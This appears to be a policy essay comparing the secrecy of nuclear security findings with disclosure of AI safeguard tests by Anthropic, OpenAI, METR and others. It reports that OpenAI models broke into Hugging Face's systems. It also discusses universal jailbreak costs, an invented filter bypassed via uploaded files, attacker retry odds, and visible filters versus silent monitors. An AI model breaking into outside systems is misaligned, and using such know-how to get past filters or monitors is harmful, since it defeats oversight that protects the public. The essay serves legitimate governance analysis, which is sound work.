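On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) that the missing material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White added, calling it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

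Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but said this did not rule out showing it privately to a committee. He also thought Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's stated reason is a much weaker answer to Byrne's second request than to his first. A parliamentary committee does not build AI models, so the information could help a competitor only if someone leaked it. That risk grows with each person who sees the document, but Anthropic had already accepted it with METR's staff. US law requires that committees of Congress receive a protected version of the NRC's security results, whereas Byrne's letter did not cite any power to compel Anthropic to hand over the report. Mowshowitz has suggested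 that the US Congress subpoena the company.

### What the UK's testers publish

The UK government tests AI models through its AI Security Institute. David Reed, a Conservative MP, asked whether ministers had spoken to their American counterparts about Anthropic's recent decision to pause a release. In *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a written parliamentary answer of 3 December, the Foreign Office said that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". The answer mentioned regular talks with the United States on AI, but it did not mention the pause or give any test results.

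The institute does publish some findings about safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that its testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they examined. It also said that experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

The institute's figures are good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but they do not help anyone decide which company's safeguards to trust, because the institute did not name the two models. The number of hours is easier to understand than a percentage of blocked prompts because it gives some idea of how much work an attack would take. But it depends heavily on the testers' skill, and a less expert attacker might need much longer or never succeed.

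### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its misuse classifiers were not good enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation, reports that the company had already stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers still fell short of "the standard that we believe more capable models require".

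Press reports sometimes confused the pause on general release with another decision in the same essay. CyberScoop described a six-week delay to a model's release. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the delay of at least six weeks was to the training of the next model, and that Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted it. Anthropic paused general release because it had found a shortfall in its classifiers, and the pause is to end when they are improved. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported the pause as a decision about release.

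Amodei's explanation does not give the classifiers' test results, define the standard they missed, or identify the kind of misuse involved. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the classifiers narrowly failed a demanding test or had a serious weakness. When the pause ends, they also will not be able to check whether the classifiers improved or the company lowered the standard.

The wording also leaves open how well the filters protect the models already on sale. The phrase "more capable models" suggests that Anthropic considers the filters adequate for its current models. That is reasonable if the danger grows with a model's abilities, but readers have to trust the company that the filters are adequate.

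Even so, the announcement is more believable than a favourable verdict with the same amount of evidence would be. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, and Amodei called the delays costly. A company has little reason to invent a flaw that stops it from selling its newest products. It might benefit from appearing careful, especially while it is asking for legislation, but it could have done that at lower cost.

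There is also a case for keeping the details private for now. A description of what the classifiers miss would help people who want to misuse the current models, if those models rely on the same classifiers. An overall score, or a statement of what the classifiers must achieve before the pause ends, would help them much less.

According to Ortutay, Amodei's proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or government-licensed organisations, and evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies. For now, METR and the others work at Anthropic on terms the company has agreed to.

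### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a company's staff feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

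The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged people at the company from disagreeing openly about safety.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI could have wanted its staff to work with METR and still have had rules about what they shared and how. The public does not know what the three told METR, so it cannot judge whether they broke such rules or whether the rules were reasonable. Whoever was right, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving an evaluator may say less in the next interview. That could limit assessments like METR's of Anthropic, which relied on about 15 interviews.

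SB 53 gives such employees only limited protection. It covers staff who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It does not list independent evaluators among the people they may tell.

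## What the nuclear record suggests for verdicts on AI safeguards

A company can reach the right verdict on its own models without presenting enough evidence to establish it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of newer evidence such as its own tests, but called the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this".

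Most readers of a bare verdict, a rating or conclusion published without its evidence, cannot make that kind of check. They can only ask how someone reached it. The NRC's record suggests six conditions that make a bare verdict informative:

- The grader is independent of the company.
- The scale is public and stable.
- The plants or models are similar enough to compare.
- Readers know what the test covered and when it took place.
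- A bad rating obliges the company to correct the problem.
- Someone besides the grader sees the evidence and can say in public whether the rating is fair.

These conditions are an inference from the NRC's history, not a published standard. Researchers often apply nuclear history to AI, but they usually draw on other parts of it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works, on subjects from the secrecy of the Manhattan Project to arms control and reactor safety. It discusses the NRC as a possible model for an AI regulator, but doesn't discuss the security findings that the NRC withholds.

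Work on outside reviews of AI companies comes closer. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that the World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps its plant reviews confidential, though a plant can disclose that a review took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares evaluators who work inside AI companies with the inspectors the NRC stations at every plant.

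### Who grades, and on what scale

The NRC largely meets the first condition, because its inspectors work for the regulator. It will do so less well when licensees run the mock attacks themselves.

AI developers usually assess their own safeguards, and outside evaluators see internal systems only by invitation. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company that arranges reviews case by case may ask for one when it expects a good result. The first visits were also short. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face.

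Outsiders can test a public model without going inside the company, whereas nobody can stage an attack on a nuclear plant without permission. The research nonprofit FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under the same conditions, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", a reusable technique that gets past the safeguards for more than three quarters of harmful requests in one field. The estimated cost differed more than a hundredfold between the weakest and strongest models.

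Readers can compare companies on that public scale. FAR.AI says the strongest models resisted the attacks it tried, but cautions that this "is not a certificate of safety".

Companies' own scales are harder to use because the companies can change them. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who want to cause harm, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but a reader who saw only "threshold not met" would not know that the threshold had changed.

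The NRC also changed its scale in 2026, but it told readers to expect fewer findings of very low safety significance, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates*.

A rating scale also needs enough levels to show when a risk changes. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. That change would not have shown on a scale with only "low" and "high", similar to the NRC's public display, which divides findings into green and blue. Even Anthropic's finer scale did not show a drop in confidence. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of it because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

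### What the test covered, and when

In January 2026 the United States had 55 operating nuclear power plants with 94 reactors, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026). One regulator oversees them all, and they must all defend against the same defined threat, so a blue mark at one plant can be compared with green marks at the others.

AI models differ from one another more than nuclear plants do, both in what they can do and in how people access them, and developers set their own tests. A pass or fail verdict may not distinguish between models at all. Every system in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* would fail a test that required its safeguards to stop every expert, so measuring the effort needed to get past them is more useful.

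The NRC also gave readers some idea of what its inspectors had covered. Before the 2026 overhaul, the security programme consisted of 11 procedures, each carried out every one, two or three years, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. Readers didn't know the dates of future inspections, but they could assume that inspectors would examine each area at least once every three years.

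Verdicts on AI safeguards are seriously weak on coverage. According to The Next Web, the eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in August left 133 million conversations with contractors without the company's filters against biological weapons. A test of how well a filter recognises dangerous requests gives no information about conversations that never reach the filter. A verdict on such a safeguard should therefore state what share of the model's use it covers.

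Members of Congress asked Anthropic about coverage after the company disclosed three security incidents involving its models. In a letter from Rep. Casar's office, they asked which period, models and kinds of test the company's review of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether it could now confirm that there had been no other incidents. Coverage matters because three incidents in a complete search would be more reassuring than three in a small sample.

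The date of a test matters more for an AI safeguard than for a nuclear plant because developers can change a filter quickly. After releasing its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic retrained the biology filter to block far fewer harmless requests. The company checked that the new filter would still generally catch harmful ones, but a test of the launch version would no longer describe the product. An exercise at a nuclear plant may still be informative after three years if the plant has changed little, while a filter test may not be informative after three months unless the developer confirms that it still uses the same version.

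### Who makes the company fix the problem

A bad rating from the NRC has consequences even when the public cannot read the details. The licensee must keep compensatory measures in place until it has corrected the weakness. In one annual report to Congress, the NRC said these measures provide "an equivalent level of protection". That claim is probably too strong, but the requirement to act makes a blue mark less alarming.

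AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to do about an evaluator's findings. After METR's three-week visit, Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings. But according to Charnock and colleagues, METR's public report described no formal procedure for what would happen if the company refused to act. They propose that a named senior employee be responsible for the response, that unresolved concerns go to the board, and that the most serious go to a government body. They also want the company to publish which recommendations it accepts and report its progress.

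### Who else sees the evidence

In 2003, GAO showed the value of a second reader when its staff read the inspection reports behind the NRC's mild ratings and found an account of a sleeping guard. Insurers can also act as second readers. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and gives operators report cards. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), these inspections help the industry's mutual insurer set premiums. An insurer that accepts an overly generous report may lose money, so it has a reason to read carefully. But operators already had liability insurance when the accident happened, so an insurer's interest doesn't guarantee safety.

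On this condition, some AI practice is better than the NRC's. For its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed all the redacted text to METR and an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2025) concluded that they were justified on balance. METR (2026) again received an unredacted version when it reviewed another Anthropic report in March 2026, and it summarized the redactions in its review. Nobody appears to have done the same for the NRC's cover letters, since the panel that UCS proposed never formed.

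*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends that companies give trusted evaluators and regulators more detail than the public, but accepts that for now companies will decide who receives what. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web reported that the Trust had not used this power.

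### An invented filter at five levels of disclosure

In this invented example, a company has a filter to stop its model from helping people make biological weapons. An outside team tests the filter in February with 1,000 disguised requests, and the company has said in advance that the filter must block 95 per cent of them.

| How the request reaches the model | Requests | Blocked | Share blocked |
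|---|---|---|---|
| Typed into the chat | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| Hidden in an uploaded file | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All requests | 1,000 | 951 | 95.1% |

The filter passes, but the team rates the problem with files as serious. The company temporarily stops new customers from uploading files. Eight weeks later it installs a retrained filter, which blocks 98 of 100 requests in a second test with files.

The company could tell the public about this in five ways. Four resemble the options that the NRC's staff gave the Commissioners in 2006, and the fifth, a pass-or-fail verdict, resembles the green and blue display of 2012. The regulator's column is for a regulator that sees only what the company publishes.

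| What the company publishes | What a user gains | What a regulator gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| "An outside team tested the filter in February" | The knowledge that someone looked | A date, and a team to question | Almost nothing |
| "The filter passed" | Some confidence, more than the results justify | No sign of a problem | A slight reason to try another model |
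| "One serious weakness, in uploaded files; temporary restriction in place" | A reason to limit uploads or wait | Grounds to set a deadline and check the repair | A good place to start |
| A report after the repair, without the wording of the requests | Results to compare with other products | The means to question the test and the pass mark | A method to try on models that still have the weakness |

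Announcing that a test took place is safe but tells users very little. Charnock and colleagues warn that such an announcement could create "a false sense of security" if people took it as a sign that the company's practices were adequate.

The pass is true but more misleading, because it depends on the team's choice to put only a tenth of its requests in files. With 500 requests of each kind and the same blocking rates, the filter would have stopped 795 out of 1,000 and failed badly. A reader who knew the pass mark but not the mix of requests could not tell that the result depended on that mix.

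This is a problem for one of the options in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. In its "more ambitious" approach, a company publishes the overall result of a review and privately gives a summary to business customers, industry bodies and government. That works well for those who receive the summary, but the public would see only the overall result. In the invented case, that result is a pass, which is true but is the least helpful fact about the filter.

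Users gain most when a verdict goes beyond a pass to state how severe a problem is, what area it affects and whether it has been repaired. With that information, a hospital or university that uses the model could block uploads until the company fixed the filter, and a regulator would know what to ask. The company would not have to release any test requests.

The report after the repair also lets readers check the grader. They could object that a tenth was too small a share for files. They could also see that 98 blocked requests out of 100 leave some doubt. If those requests were a fair sample, the true blocking rate could plausibly be anywhere between 93 and 99.8 per cent.

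Such a report would carry some risk even if it were carefully edited. In 2006 the NRC's staff warned that people might work out a plant's weaknesses from redacted reports "through process of elimination". If the company described its results for typed text and images and blacked out one other section, an attacker would have a good idea of what to try.

### How much the attacker gains

The NRC's staff never had to consider an attacker who could attack the same plant a hundred times, but someone who wants to misuse a public model can easily try one request after another. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) explains why repeated attacks make secrecy less useful. It compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may stop the first intruder, but later ones will walk round it, especially if the first can tell them where it is.

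By this reasoning, secrecy helps most when an attacker has only one chance, learns nothing from failing and cannot tell others. An assault on a nuclear plant comes close to meeting these conditions, but an attack on a public model's filter is nearly the opposite, because the attacker can make many requests, see whether each one worked and post the successful ones online.

In the invented case, 40 per cent of attempts using files succeed, so an attacker who knows that files are the weak route needs 2.5 attempts on average. Suppose an attacker who does not know this has to try ten routes in turn, and the other nine are as well protected as typed text. This attacker needs about 17 attempts. Keeping the weak route secret protects the company very little if attackers can keep trying without penalty, but much more if the company suspends an account after three blocked requests.

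| | Attacker knows the weak route | Attacker searches ten routes |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts needed, with no limit | 2.5 | 17 |
| Chance of success within three attempts | 78% | 14% |

Swire made a similar point about defenders who keep moving their pits, so that every attack is like a first one. Suspending accounts has some of that effect, although an attacker with many accounts can get around it. The more effectively a company limits repeated attempts, the more reason it has to keep the weak area secret until the weakness is fixed.

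Swire also distinguished the pit from a hidden camera, which an intruder can pass many times without learning where it is. AI companies have safeguards of both kinds. A user can tell when a filter refuses a request, but not when a monitor silently flags a conversation for staff to read. A company therefore has a stronger case for withholding details of its silent monitoring than of its filters, though this extends Swire's argument, which concerned firewalls, ordinary software and encryption.

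### The case for withholding

A weakness in one model may exist in others. The NRC's internal guide made the same argument about nuclear plants in 2005, and the argument may be stronger for AI, because companies train their models in similar ways and attackers can try a method on all of them in an afternoon. If the invented company repaired its filter in April and published the attack method in May, it could help someone get past the filter of a competitor that had never looked for the problem.

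The NRC can write privately to every licensee and, if necessary, order them to act. No AI regulator has done the equivalent for every developer of a powerful model. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of a later article by Swire, says publication helps defenders more when a product has many users, when nobody can warn the friendly ones privately, and when nobody can make them install the fix. The few leading AI companies could warn each other privately, but the many firms that run their own copies of downloadable models would probably have to learn of a problem from a public notice, which attackers would read too.

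Repair is also harder once people have downloaded a model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can install a new filter for all its customers at once, faster than a plant can rebuild a fence. But a company cannot recall downloaded copies, and people who run their own copy can leave out a separate filter. If findings can be published only after the repair, they might never be published. Publishing them at once would describe a weakness that many copies will always have. The best time to find such a weakness is before the release, when the company can still decide to keep the model on its own computers.

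The NRC's worry about targeting also applies to AI. FAR.AI expects people refused by one model to try others, so a public ranking could show them where to start. Without a ranking, they could still find out by trying each model, but that takes time, and each attempt gives the companies another chance to notice them.

The harms and benefits also differ in size. If a single successful attack could help someone start an epidemic, even a small increase in an attacker's chances may outweigh the benefit to users, most of whom cannot act on what they read. The table above understates this argument because it counts attempts rather than deaths.

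Publishing the test requests would also let a developer train its filter to block those exact requests, so the next test could overstate how well the filter works. FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks. GAO found a similar problem at nuclear plants, where licensees strengthened their defences for exercises they knew were coming.

Finally, AI companies can often refuse an evaluator, whereas nuclear licensees must accept NRC inspections. Charnock and colleagues, who favour detailed public reports at least quarterly, acknowledge that the risk of disclosure may make companies less willing to take part. They discuss an exit clause that would let a company block the findings as long as the public learned that the review took place. An unpublished review may still lead to a repair, while insisting on publication could result in no review.

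These are good reasons to withhold the wording of successful attacks, to delay naming the weak area until the company has repaired it, and to warn other developers before publishing the method. They are much weaker reasons to withhold how serious the problem was, what share of the model's use the test covered, when the test took place, or whether the repair is finished, because an attacker can't learn what to type from any of those facts. An attacker could still use the severity to choose which model to target while the weakness is open, so a company with only a temporary measure in place has some reason to delay publishing the severity too, but only until the repair is finished.

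### Secrets kept from competitors

Critics suspected the NRC of hiding embarrassing results, but the agency had no commercial reason for secrecy, as AI companies do. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a summary of another article by Swire, treats security and competitive motives separately because publishing something may help a company's security and hurt its business, or the reverse.

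Since Anthropic redacts on both grounds, readers need to know which one applies to each passage. They should want a passage removed from every public version if it would help someone make a weapon, but it is reasonable to request a confidential copy, as Byrne did, if the passage would help a competitor train a model. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]". That is more open than the NRC's 2006 practice of not disclosing some inspections until repairs were made, but the entry doesn't indicate the appendix's subject or why it was redacted.

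*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* warns that readers may suspect a company of using redactions to hide bad findings. Charnock and colleagues would let companies redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and would have the evaluator say whether any redaction affects the conclusions. OpenAI's agreement for the Hugging Face investigation was looser, allowing the company to redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. METR and Redwood Research did, however, describe how much the redactions mattered.

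Anonymous totals, one of the NRC's safer ways of informing the public, would also work less well for AI. An annual count of serious findings at 55 plants gives an attacker little idea which plant to choose. But only four companies took part in METR's pilot study in early 2026. If METR had reported one serious weakness without naming the company, all four would have been obvious suspects, and the three without the problem would have had a strong incentive to say so.
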